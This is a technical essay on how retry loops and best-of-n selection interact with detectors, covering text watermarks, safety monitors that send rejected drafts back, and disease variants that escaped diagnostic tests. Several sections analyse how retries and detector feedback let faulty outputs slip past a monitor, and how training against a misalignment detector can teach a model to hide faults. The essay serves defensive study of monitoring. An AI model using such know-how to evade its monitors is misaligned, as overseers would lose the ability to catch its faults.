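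An ordinary green-list watermark favours green tokens one at a time, after the preceding words are fixed. If a model has never trained on the text, its most likely next word is then green only as often as chance predicts. WaterMax selects whole passages, including the preceding words, and tends to keep those in which the natural next word happens to be green. A model similar to the one that generated the text predicts many of the same words, so its predictions are green more often than chance even if it never trained on the text.

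Fernandez and colleagues confirmed this by running the test on a model that had not been trained on watermarked text, using about 100,000 tokens from each method. The p-value was 0.93 for the green-list watermark with ordinary sampling and 0.76 with beam search, but one in a million for WaterMax. A company that relied on the test with WaterMax could accuse a competitor that had never used its text.

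This result concerns the test's validity. Fernandez and colleagues did not train a model on WaterMax text, so a model trained on it might still pick up some trace. Detecting that trace would require comparing the suspect model with similar models known not to have trained on the text, as Meeus and colleagues did for canaries. The news texts that Liu and colleagues regenerated until they reached z = 20 could cause the same false alarm, but their test avoided it by scoring what the trained models wrote. Choosing training texts with a selector that does not use the watermark key, such as a reward model or test suite, should not make the predictions of a model that never trained on those texts look watermarked.

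## Monitors that send rejected outputs back for another try

WaterMax keeps the text in which its detector finds the strongest mark. A monitor that sends rejected outputs back for another try does the reverse, releasing only outputs in which it finds nothing. The detector itself does the selecting, which corresponds to ρ = −1 in the earlier formula for correlated scores. Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts replies to customers, and a second model checks each draft for promises the bank cannot keep. The software discards any draft the second model flags and requests a new one. Every reply that reaches a customer has then passed the check, including those with a promise the second model missed.

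### What retries add to the risk

Let p be the share of drafts with a fault, b the share of faulty drafts that the monitor misses, and a the share of sound drafts that set off a false alarm. A draft is faulty and passes with probability pb. It is sound and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). Call the sum of these two w, the chance that a draft passes at all. The loop releases a faulty output on the first try with probability pb, on the second with probability (1 − w)pb, on the third with probability (1 − w)²pb, and so on. These add up to pb/w, so the chance that a loop without a limit ends in a faulty output is

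pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

A monitor with b = 0.2 and a = 0.01 misses 20 percent of faulty drafts and rejects 1 percent of good ones. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty, a system that gives up after an alarm ships a faulty output in 2.0 percent of requests, and unlimited retries raise this only to 2.2 percent. If 95 percent of drafts are faulty, unlimited retries raise the figure from 19 to 79 percent, and a limit of five tries brings it down to about 59 percent.

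Drafts that pass on later tries are no worse than those that pass on the first. At p = 0.95, 79 percent of the drafts that pass on the first try are faulty. Without retries, the system releases nothing in 76 percent of requests. Retrying gives those requests an output, but one that is just as likely to be faulty. It also raises the share of requests that get a sound output from 5 percent to 21 percent. Whether retrying is worth it depends on how much harm a faulty output does compared with no output.

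### Tasks that keep failing

Retries can have different effects at the same average fault rate, because some tasks may produce faults far more often than others. The table shows how often a request ends in a faulty output with the same monitor. In the last column, the average fault rate is again 10 percent, but a tenth of tasks always produce faulty drafts and the rest never do.

| Tries allowed | Every task faulty 10% of the time | Every task faulty 95% of the time | A tenth of tasks always faulty |
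|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 33% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 59% | 6.7% |
| No limit | 2.2% | 79% | 10% |

A trial with one draft per task would give the same result for the first and last columns. With retries, the risk in the last column rises fivefold, because the loop keeps requesting new drafts for tasks the model cannot do until the monitor wrongly accepts one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in coding exercises. They resampled programs until one passed the ordinary unit tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set of hidden tests. The share of accepted programs that were faulty rose with the number of tries, even though each try was a fresh sample. Most tasks were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy ones within a few tries, so later acceptances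 came mainly from the hard ones.

Their theoretical model, with its figures for Llama 3.1 8B, treats 58 percent of tasks as easy, with an 87 percent chance of a correct program, and 42 percent as hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones. The probability that a task is hard rises from 42 percent to 83 percent after one rejection and 97 percent after two. The chance that an accepted program is faulty therefore rises from 16 percent on the first try to 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

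If accepting a faulty program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, because it has a 15 percent chance of yielding an accepted correct program and a 21 percent chance of yielding an accepted faulty one. It would then be better to stop after two tries, even if computing were free. In the experiments, when the harm from a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models shown. The share of faulty programs rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why, so the best limit has to be measured on each system.

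### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that each draft is a fresh sample with the same fault rate, and that the monitor is equally likely to miss any faulty draft, whatever happened on earlier tries. The second assumption can matter as much as the fault rate. Suppose the monitor misses every fault in 20 percent of tasks and catches every fault in the other 80 percent, so its overall miss rate is still 20 percent. At p = 0.95, unlimited retries now leave the risk at 19 percent instead of raising it to 79 percent, because retries add no risk in tasks where the monitor catches every fault. In those tasks, the loop continues until the model produces a sound draft, which takes about 20 tries on average.

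A real monitor probably falls between these extremes. A judge model that samples its own answers may reject a fault once and accept the same fault later. In the worst case, the software resubmits a faulty output unchanged. If the monitor has a 20 percent chance of missing the fault on each try, it has a 67 percent chance of accepting the output within five tries.

Many loops also give the generator the monitor's reason for rejecting its draft, which can change both p and b. Suppose p is 0.95 on the first try and the system allows five tries. If the explanation helps the generator fix the fault, so that p falls to 0.3 on later tries, the chance of shipping a faulty output is 25 percent, compared with 59 percent without feedback. But the generator may instead change what the monitor detected and leave the fault in place. If p stays at 0.95 and the miss rate b rises to 0.5 on later tries, the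 chance of shipping a faulty output rises to 84 percent. Either change can raise the pass rate, so measuring the effect of feedback requires checking separately whether the accepted outputs are sound.

### A chlamydia variant that two tests missed

Medical testing offers natural examples of detection followed by removal, because doctors treat the infections that a test detects, while those it misses can continue to spread. In Sweden, two widely used tests for the sexually transmitted bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*, made by Abbott and Roche, targeted the same region of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. A new variant had lost 377 base pairs in that region, so neither test could detect it. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different sequence and detected the variant.

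Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, analysed positive samples from 12 counties, collected in late 2006 and early 2007. The variant made up 20 to 64 percent of cases in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7 to 19 percent in the four that had used the Becton Dickinson test.

The routine statistics had been misleading. In counties with Abbott or Roche tests, the share of positive results fell from 7.8 percent in the first half of 2004 to 6.7 percent in the first half of 2006. Elsewhere it stayed at 7.8 or 7.9 percent. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. Laboratories reported 32,555 cases that year, so by that estimate they missed about one case in five.

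When laboratories changed their tests, reported cases rose 45 percent to 47,099 in 2007. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* describes this as a catch-up effect, although reported cases had also been rising since the late 1990s. The variant's share of positive samples then fell from 56 percent in 2007 to 6.5 percent in 2015 in two counties that had used Roche tests, and from 19 to 5.2 percent in two that had used the Becton Dickinson test.

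The county differences are strong evidence that failed detection helped the variant spread, but how people met and infected one another also mattered. *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011) reports that the variant was as fit as ordinary chlamydia in the laboratory. It attributes the rapid spread to missed diagnoses and to the variant's arrival among people who transmitted infections frequently. Equal fitness alone would not explain the later decline, since losing the advantage of escaping detection should only have stopped the variant's share from growing. Laboratory tests may have missed a small disadvantage, or ordinary strains may have spread faster for other reasons.

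### Malaria parasites that lack the tested protein

Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria, the deadliest form, detect a protein called HRP2 in the patient's blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for it. Many tests also react weakly to a related protein, HRP3, so parasites that lack both genes are the hardest to detect. Health workers who rely on a negative result may leave infected patients untreated, and mosquitoes can then spread the parasites to other people.

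Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms near Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7 percent of falciparum infections because the parasites lacked the HRP2 gene. The estimate was 14.9 percent in Tigray and 1.1 percent in Gambella. The World Health Organization recommends changing tests when this share exceeds 5 percent. The parasites without the gene shared a long, nearly identical stretch of DNA next to the deletion, which suggests they descended from a recent common ancestor and multiplied quickly.

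The share was even higher in neighbouring Eritrea. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* describes a 2016 survey in which parasites without the HRP2 gene had infected 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another. Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests in mid-2016. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 9.4 percent of 715 samples had the deletion in 2019.

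The large apparent fall after the change of test is between surveys of different places. The original hospitals had too few malaria patients in 2019 to supply any samples. In Gash Barka, a zone with data from both periods, the share fell only from 10.8 percent in 2013–2014 to 6.4 percent in 2019. Mihreteab and colleagues acknowledge that differences in sampling and laboratory methods could also have contributed to the decline.

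A decline would fit the modelling by Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*. They estimate that a parasite without the HRP2 gene contributes 96.4 percent as much to new infections each day as an ordinary one, leaving aside any advantage in escaping tests. Such parasites should therefore become less common where health workers stop relying on HRP2 tests.

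Testing did not create these deletions, however. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found that parasites with the deletions were already circulating before HRP2 tests became widespread in Ethiopia. Watson and colleagues note that the deletions in Peru emerged in areas that had never relied on the tests, so something else must have favoured them or allowed them to spread. By 2023, surveys had found deletions in 40 of 47 countries, but this number does not show how many of those countries have the problem because of testing.

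### Selection with and without inheritance

The comparison with disease is limited because a missed infection can cause new infections with the same deletion, so a small advantage grows over time. If a variant starts at 1 percent of infections and causes 20 percent more new infections per generation than the ordinary strain, it makes up about 28 percent of infections after 20 generations.

When a fixed model writes each draft independently, a faulty reply that the monitor misses doesn't affect later drafts, which have the same fault rate and the same chance of escaping detection. The risk rises with each retry within a request, up to the limit given by the formula, and starts again from the same point at the next request. Many faulty outputs may still be shipped over the course of a million requests.

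Training a model against a monitor, by contrast, can teach it to conceal faults instead of avoiding them. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* contrasts this with selection in an example where 10 percent of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developers discard each model that fails and train a new one by another method, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. This is the retry formula with p = 0.9 and a = b = 0.1. If they use the test as a training objective instead, the chance would probably stay near 10 percent, according to the post.

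A commenter replied that the methods may succeed or fail together, because alignment could be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every method works and a 90 percent chance that none does. Repeating the process until a model passes then gives an aligned model only 10 percent of the time, the same as if the developers had never tested. The advantage of selection over training in this example depends on having methods that fail independently.

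When accepted outputs shape later ones, the later outputs can inherit the traits that were selected. An agent may edit its last draft instead of starting again, or save notes on what passed. A company may train its next model on outputs that the monitor accepted. Li and colleagues studied programs that also build on earlier selections, by rewriting an agent and keeping the versions that score well.

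Suppose a new model reproduces the mix of outputs that the monitor accepted, and that the monitor's misses depend on stable features of the text rather than chance. Starting from p = 0.1, one round of this reduces faults from 10 to 2.2 percent, but the monitor's miss rate rises from 20 to 100 percent because every remaining fault is of a kind it misses. Starting from p = 0.95, the new model would still produce faults 79 percent of the time, and the monitor would miss all of them.

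### Logging, limits and a monitor outside the loop

If the system saves only the final output, its records show nothing but passes. Logging every draft and every rejection preserves the alarms that the loop would otherwise erase, and it allows operators to estimate the fault rate. If the monitor rejects a share f of first drafts, then

p = (f − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the monitor used above, a rejection rate of 8.9 percent implies that 10 percent of drafts are faulty, and a rate of 76 percent implies that 95 percent are. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the values of a and b, which operators have to measure on outputs whose faults they already know.

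Grouping the log by task also reveals persistent faults. In the example where a tenth of tasks always fail, one rejection raises the probability that a task belongs to that group from 10 to 90 percent, and a second raises it to 99.9 percent. A limit of two tries would reduce the risk from 10 percent with unlimited retries to 3.6 percent. It would lose very few sound outputs, because the monitor would reject only one good task in 10,000 twice. After the second rejection, the system can release nothing or pass the task to a person. The system has to count tries by task, including resubmissions, since a user or agent would otherwise restart the count by sending the same request again.

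*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out a stricter rule, under which a single failed check ends the review. Each passed check multiplies a running evidence value by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. With q = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the value must reach 100, so the reviewer needs three passes (5³ = 125). The 1 percent limit applies to one review, and it rises to 5 percent if the operator allows five separate reviews of the same claim.

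A second monitor can also reduce the risk if it misses different outputs from the first. At p = 0.95, requiring a draft to pass two independent monitors, each with b = 0.2 and a = 0.01, lowers the risk with unlimited retries from 79 to 44 percent. If both monitors missed the same outputs, the risk would stay at about 79 percent.

Test makers took a similar approach after the Swedish outbreak. According to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*, Abbott and Roche both introduced two-target tests in 2008. Abbott added a second sequence on the plasmid, while Roche added a gene on the chromosome. Roche's targets are more independent, since a strain that lost the whole plasmid would escape both of Abbott's. Similarly, two monitors that both read a model's reasoning can both miss a problem if the reasoning omits the relevant information. For malaria, Watson and colleagues suggest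 tests with two target proteins, or using different tests within the same population so that a parasite that escapes one test may face a different one in the next patient. They caution that the main alternative to HRP2 tests is less sensitive, so parasites without HRP2 may still have some advantage.

New tests can develop blind spots too. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* reports that a different chlamydia test missed another variant in Finland in 2019. Operators therefore need a way to find problems that every monitor in the loop misses.

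One way to detect faults among accepted outputs is to keep a reserve monitor outside the loop. It checks those outputs, but its alarms never trigger another try. Suppose it misses 30 percent of faults, independently of the first monitor, and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It would flag about 2.5 percent of accepted outputs if 10 percent of drafts were faulty, and about 56 percent if 95 percent of drafts were faulty. The monitor in the loop is more accurate but can't show this difference, because it has passed every accepted output.

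Swedish laboratories found the chlamydia variant in much this way. After recorded cases in Halland County fell unexpectedly by 25 percent, two researchers tested samples with both the usual Abbott test and one that looked for a gene on the chromosome. In 13 percent of the samples, only the second test was positive. A drop in a monitor's alarms is just as ambiguous, because the model may be producing fewer faults or the monitor may be missing more of them.

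The blog post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the related point that some measures of alignment are better kept out of training, so that developers can still use them to measure alignment afterward. The same applies to retries. If the reserve monitor flags a reply from the bank's chatbot, a person can withdraw the reply and investigate the cause. If the software requests another draft instead, the reserve monitor becomes part of the selector, and its alarm rate on released replies falls to zero whatever they contain.

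## Designs that select for the marker or restore it

A system can also watermark text by keeping the drafts that a detector scores highest. The model needs no modification, because every text gets some score under a secret key by chance, and some drafts will happen to score well.

### Writing a watermark by choosing drafts

Giboulot and Furon's *WaterMax* starts with the simplest version, in which an ordinary model writes n complete answers and the system returns the one with the lowest p-value. If the detector's false positive rate is a, the detector flags the returned answer with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. This is the same formula as the earlier ceiling on the miss rate, with false positives in place of misses. At a false positive rate of one in a million, choosing from sixteen answers gives a detection rate of 0.0016 percent. Reaching 96 percent would take more than three million answers.

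WaterMax needs far less computation because it chooses one chunk at a time. The model drafts several versions of the next chunk, which might be 16 tokens long. The software then uses the key to compute a number for each token from that token and the few before it. These numbers look like random draws from a standard normal distribution. The software adds up the numbers in each draft and appends the draft with the highest total to the text. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for all L tokens and divides the total by √L.

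The evidence accumulates from chunk to chunk. The best of ten drafts of a chunk scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a text of 16 chunks chosen this way has an expected z-score of √16 × 1.54, or 6.2. Choosing once among ten complete texts gives an expected z-score of only 1.54. A false positive rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75, at which Giboulot and Furon's formula predicts a detection rate of about 99 percent for the 16-chunk text.

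The measurements came close to this prediction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 296 news articles, book summaries and stories of up to 256 tokens. WaterMax's detection rate was close to 100 percent at every temperature from 0.8 to 1.2, whereas Gumbel-max's was high only at the higher temperatures. In the most cautious setting, WaterMax had almost no effect on perplexity. It took about five times as long as the green-list scheme or Gumbel-max to generate a text.

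All drafts of a chunk get the same numbers until their tokens differ, so Giboulot and Furon use beam search to give each draft a different opening of four or six tokens.

A few edits can remove the watermark at such a strict threshold. In the recommended setting, each number depends on six tokens, so changing about 4 percent of tokens at random alters a fifth of the numbers. This lowers the expected z-score to 4.9 and the predicted detection rate to 59 percent. In the experiments, WaterMax still withstood partial edits better than the other schemes at low temperatures, but no scheme survived translation into another language and back.

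Fernandez and colleagues got much weaker results from WaterMax when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote passages from Dickens. They tried chunks of 4, 8 and 16 tokens with four or eight drafts each, and call the weak detection surprising. With 16-token chunks and eight independent drafts, the expected z-score for a 200-token passage is about 5.0. Many of the drafts were probably identical, because a faithful rewrite leaves few choices. If only two of the eight drafts are distinct, the expected z-score falls to 2.0. WaterMax thus needs freedom in wording as much as other watermarks do, although its formula for the detection rate doesn't include entropy or length.

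### Matching a target and searching over seeds

WaterMax needs a detector that scores tokens, but a system can select for any measurable feature of a text. *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It runs each sentence through a separate model and measures how strongly the activity concentrates in the sentence's most prominent features. The secret key sets a target value for each sentence, and the system drafts up to 50 versions and keeps the one closest to the target.

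SAEMark's detector computes the same values and tests whether they follow the targets for a given key. The generator applies part of this test itself and can restart the whole text if the values don't match well enough, so SAEMark includes a retry loop that selects for its own watermark. Because SAEMark needs only finished drafts, a company can use it with a model accessed through another firm's interface. Different keys can also identify different users.

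Yu and colleagues estimate the probability that at least one draft comes within 10 percent of the target. For a target two standard deviations above the mean, the probability is 61 percent with ten drafts and over 99 percent with 50. They call this the worst case, but a target two standard deviations below the mean is harder to match, because 10 percent of a smaller number is a narrower range. With their figures for the mean and spread, the probability for the lower target is only 81 percent with 50 drafts.

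With 50 drafts per sentence and a false positive rate of 1 percent, SAEMark detected 99.8 percent of marked English texts. With five drafts it detected 77.4 percent. On Python exercises it detected only 50.2 percent even with 50 drafts, slightly better than the 45.9 percent for SWEET, a watermark designed for code. A judge model rated SAEMark's answers slightly lower than unmarked ones for two of the three models tested and slightly higher for the third.

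Selecting whole sentences takes a lot of computation. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured four other watermarks that do this and found that they generated 10 to 119 tokens for every token they kept.

WaterSearch reduces the number of drafts by starting from text that already carries a watermark. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, generate five versions of each chunk, one without a watermark and four with green lists from different random seeds. They rank the versions by

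α × similarity to the unmarked version + (1 − α) × share of green tokens

With α = 0.75, a version with 40 percentage points more green tokens than the unmarked one can outscore it only if its similarity is above 0.87. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which raising α strengthened the watermark, the reverse of what this formula implies. The detector has no record of which seed produced the chosen version, so it tries all four on each chunk and takes the highest count of green tokens. It then corrects for having taken the highest of four counts and combines the results from all chunks.

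Lin and colleagues tuned the ordinary watermarks to a detection rate of about 95 percent and compared them with WaterSearch on ten tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average task score rose from 11.8 with the usual green list to 16.1 with WaterSearch, and the detection rate rose from 95.3 to 97.6 percent. Most of the gain in task score seems to come from having several drafts to choose from, because in a separate comparison, apparently with the same model, repeated sampling with a single seed scored 15.7 and WaterSearch scored 16.4.

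### Quality and the watermark compete for the same choice

A choice among n drafts can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, which is 4 bits for sixteen drafts. A quality reranker that always picks the highest-scoring draft uses all 4 bits and leaves none for the watermark. If it instead narrows the sixteen drafts to the best four, it uses 2 bits, and the watermark detector can use the other 2 to choose among those four.

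A combined score divides the choice more efficiently. Suppose sixteen unmarked drafts have quality ratings Q and watermark scores M, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The two are independent, because the drafts carry no watermark and the rater doesn't know the key. The system returns the draft with the highest value of

aQ + bM, where a² + b² = 1

The best of sixteen combined scores averages 1.77, so the returned draft gains, on average, 1.77a in quality and 1.77b in watermark score. The last two columns below show the results of applying the same rule to each of 16 chunks, as WaterMax does, with a detection threshold of z = 4.

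| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on watermark (b) | Quality gain | Watermark gain | Average z, 16 chunks | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 | almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 4.2 | 61% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 89% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 7.1 | nearly all |

Giving up a fifth of the quality gain produces 60 percent of the largest possible watermark gain. The two-stage method, which picks the draft with the strongest watermark among the four best, improves quality by 1.20 and the watermark score by 1.03. A combined score with the same watermark gain would improve quality by 1.43.

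When the system chooses once among complete texts, none of these weights is enough for reliable detection. Even if the system ignores quality, the average z-score is 1.77, far below the detection threshold. A company that already uses best-of-16 for quality therefore can't get a reliable watermark from the same sixteen drafts.

Token-level watermarks largely avoid this competition. They mark every draft before reranking, so the reranker can use all 4 bits to select for quality.

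### Restoring a watermark during rewriting

Selection can't bring back a watermark that a later model has overwritten, but that model can add a new one as it rewrites. This works across companies only if their models add watermarks that the same detector can read. Most schemes don't meet this condition because they define the watermark on tokens, and different models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. In Wang and Li's tests, a green-list detector found 99.6 percent of marked texts when it used the right tokenizer. With other tokenizers it found less than 2 percent, little more than its false positive rate of 1 percent.

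ByteMark defines the watermark on bytes, the units in which computers store text, which are the same whichever model wrote it. In English, most characters take one byte. The key and the previous eight bytes assign every possible next byte a number between 0 and 1. A model scores each candidate token by the average of its bytes' numbers and adds 2 to the logits of the top quarter of tokens. The detector averages the numbers over the finished text, counting each repeated context once, and computes

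z = √(12m) × (average − 0.5)

where m is the number of bytes counted. The average in Wang and Li's marked texts was about 0.568, so 1,000 bytes give a z-score of about 7.4.

Wang and Li tested re-embedding by having three models rewrite marked texts of about 200 tokens, first without a watermark and then with ByteMark under the same key. They report the AUROC for distinguishing the rewritten texts from human ones. The last two columns show the detection rates these figures imply at a false positive rate of 1 percent, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

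| Rewriter | AUROC, mark not restored | AUROC, mark restored | Detected, not restored | Detected, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.969 | 0.999 | 62% | 97% |
| Dipper | 0.750 | 1.000 | 8% | over 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.835 | 0.989 | 17% | 82% |

Restoring the mark helps most when the rewriter changes a lot. Parrot left much of the original watermark in place, while Dipper removed most of it and then added a strong new one. Without re-embedding, ByteMark was slightly less durable than the ordinary green list, which had AUROCs of 0.979, 0.864 and 0.899 with the same three rewriters. ByteMark's advantage therefore comes from the rewriting model embedding the mark again, since the original mark is no harder to erase.

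In a separate test, three models with different tokenizers each wrote part of the same text. The ByteMark signal stayed level across all three parts, but a green-list detector found a signal only in the part written with the detector's tokenizer.

A long editing loop may make a watermark undetectable even if some of the rewrites restore it. In the earlier example, a text of ten paragraphs starts with a z-score of 7, and one random paragraph is rewritten per round. If a share s of the rewrites restore the watermark at full strength, the average score settles at 7s instead of decaying to zero. To keep the average above a threshold of 4, at least 57 percent of rewrites have to restore the watermark. The share would need to be higher if rewritten text has a weaker watermark than the original, which is likely when the rewriter has to preserve the meaning.

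With re-embedding, a positive result shows that a participating model worked on the text, but not that it wrote the first draft. If such a model tidies a person's essay, it marks the words it writes, even though the ideas and structure are the person's own. All participants share one secret key, and Wang and Li warn that its loss would expose every participant's watermark.

### Watermarks in an agent's actions

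An agent's text may disappear when software converts it into a tool call, but a record of its actions can remain. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) put the watermark in the agent's choice of next action, such as which tool to use. They ask the model for a probability for each option, and a keyed sampler then picks one without changing those probabilities on average.

Suppose the model gives three tools probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampler first picks a group: the top tool alone with probability 0.2, the top two with probability 0.2, or all three with probability 0.6. It then picks a tool from that group, with each equally likely. The first tool's total probability is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, as the model specified, and the other two tools also keep their specified probabilities. The choice within a group can carry part of a hidden identifier. A group of one carries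 no bits, a group of two carries one, and a group of three carries one or two, so this step carries about 1.1 bits on average.

Huang and colleagues designed the code to survive missing steps and logs that break off early. Each hidden bit is the sum, modulo 2, of a different random selection of the identifier's bits, so the verifier can solve for the identifier using the equations from any large enough set of surviving steps. With ten more equations than unknown bits, the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. A 32-bit identifier would need about 38 surviving steps like the one above. Later edits to the agent's prose don't affect decoding, but the verifier needs the log of choices, the probabilities and the context of each step.

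*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which another firm resells an agent under its own name. The owner sends the suspect service a request with a secret authentication code hidden in ordinary details such as a budget or a date. The agent chooses its actions according to the watermark only when it receives such a request. Ordinary requests follow the original path, so the watermark can't affect normal work, but the resulting actions and outputs are also unmarked.

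The agent's actions encode the owner's message several times, and the verifier takes a majority vote on each bit. If tampering flips 10 percent of bits independently, the verifier recovers a 16-bit message intact 19 percent of the time with one copy and about 87 percent with five. The design also tolerates losing the end of the sequence.

Neither threat model covers running the agent several times and keeping the best run, or a search that discards branches. The designs suggest that choosing among complete runs leaves the mark intact if each run carries the whole message. Discarding branches should do little harm to AgentMark, whose code already allows for gaps, as long as the log keeps the context of the surviving steps.

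AgentMark's choice depends only on the key, the identifier, the probabilities and the context, so an agent that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the action that failed unless its history records the failure or the model changes its probabilities. If a second model overrides a choice, the log contains a wrong equation, which is harder to handle than a missing one. In LoRo-Mark, hiding a failed step in the middle of the sequence could shift every later bit to the wrong position. Majority voting wouldn't correct the shift unless the verifier could tell where the gap was.

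### Measuring the effect in a real pipeline

Operators can measure the effect of selection directly if they save every candidate. They should start with prompts from actual use and generate candidates with the production settings, including any speculative decoding, which can weaken a watermark by itself. The detector then scores every candidate before the selector runs. Its threshold should be set using unmarked texts of the same kind and stay fixed throughout the test.

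As in the code tests, the main comparison is between the selected candidate and a random candidate for the same prompt, which cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts. The operator can also use one batch of 64 candidates to get results for smaller values of n by applying the selector to random subsets of 2, 4 or 16. To check the test itself, the operator can run a selector that always picks the candidate with the lowest detection score, which should clearly increase misses.

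The operator of a retry loop should report the miss rate separately for each round. Only the harder prompts reach the later rounds, so the operator should compare third attempts with first attempts at the same prompts. If the loop edits a draft instead of starting again, the detector should score the draft before and after each edit.

To check the effect of length, the operator can also score only the first 200 tokens of every candidate, leaving out prompts with any shorter candidate, and report the result alongside the one for full texts. If a loss appears only in the full texts, it comes from length or from what follows the first 200 tokens, whereas a loss that remains at equal length suggests more predictable wording.

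The number of prompts depends on the miss rate before selection. Let b be that rate and c the rate after selection. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test with one selected and one random candidate per prompt needs about

7.85 × [b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] / (c − b)²

prompts, if misses by the two candidates are independent. For a rise of two points from 6.7 to 8.7 percent, this is 7.85 × 0.142 / 0.0004, or about 2,800 prompts. A rise from 1 to 3 percent needs about 770, and one from 20 to 22 percent about 6,500. With 1,024 prompts, as in Verma and colleagues' test of reward-based selection, the smallest rise that such a test could reliably detect from 6.7 percent is about 3.4 points.

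If the operator saves all sixteen candidates for each prompt and compares the selected one with their average miss rate, the test needs only about 1,400 prompts. Comparing average detection scores is even more sensitive. In the running example, where z-scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate corresponds to a fall of 0.28 in the average score. About 800 prompts would be enough to detect that fall, even with only one random candidate per prompt. The operator still has to report the miss rate, because selection could badly weaken the marker in a few texts while barely changing the average score.
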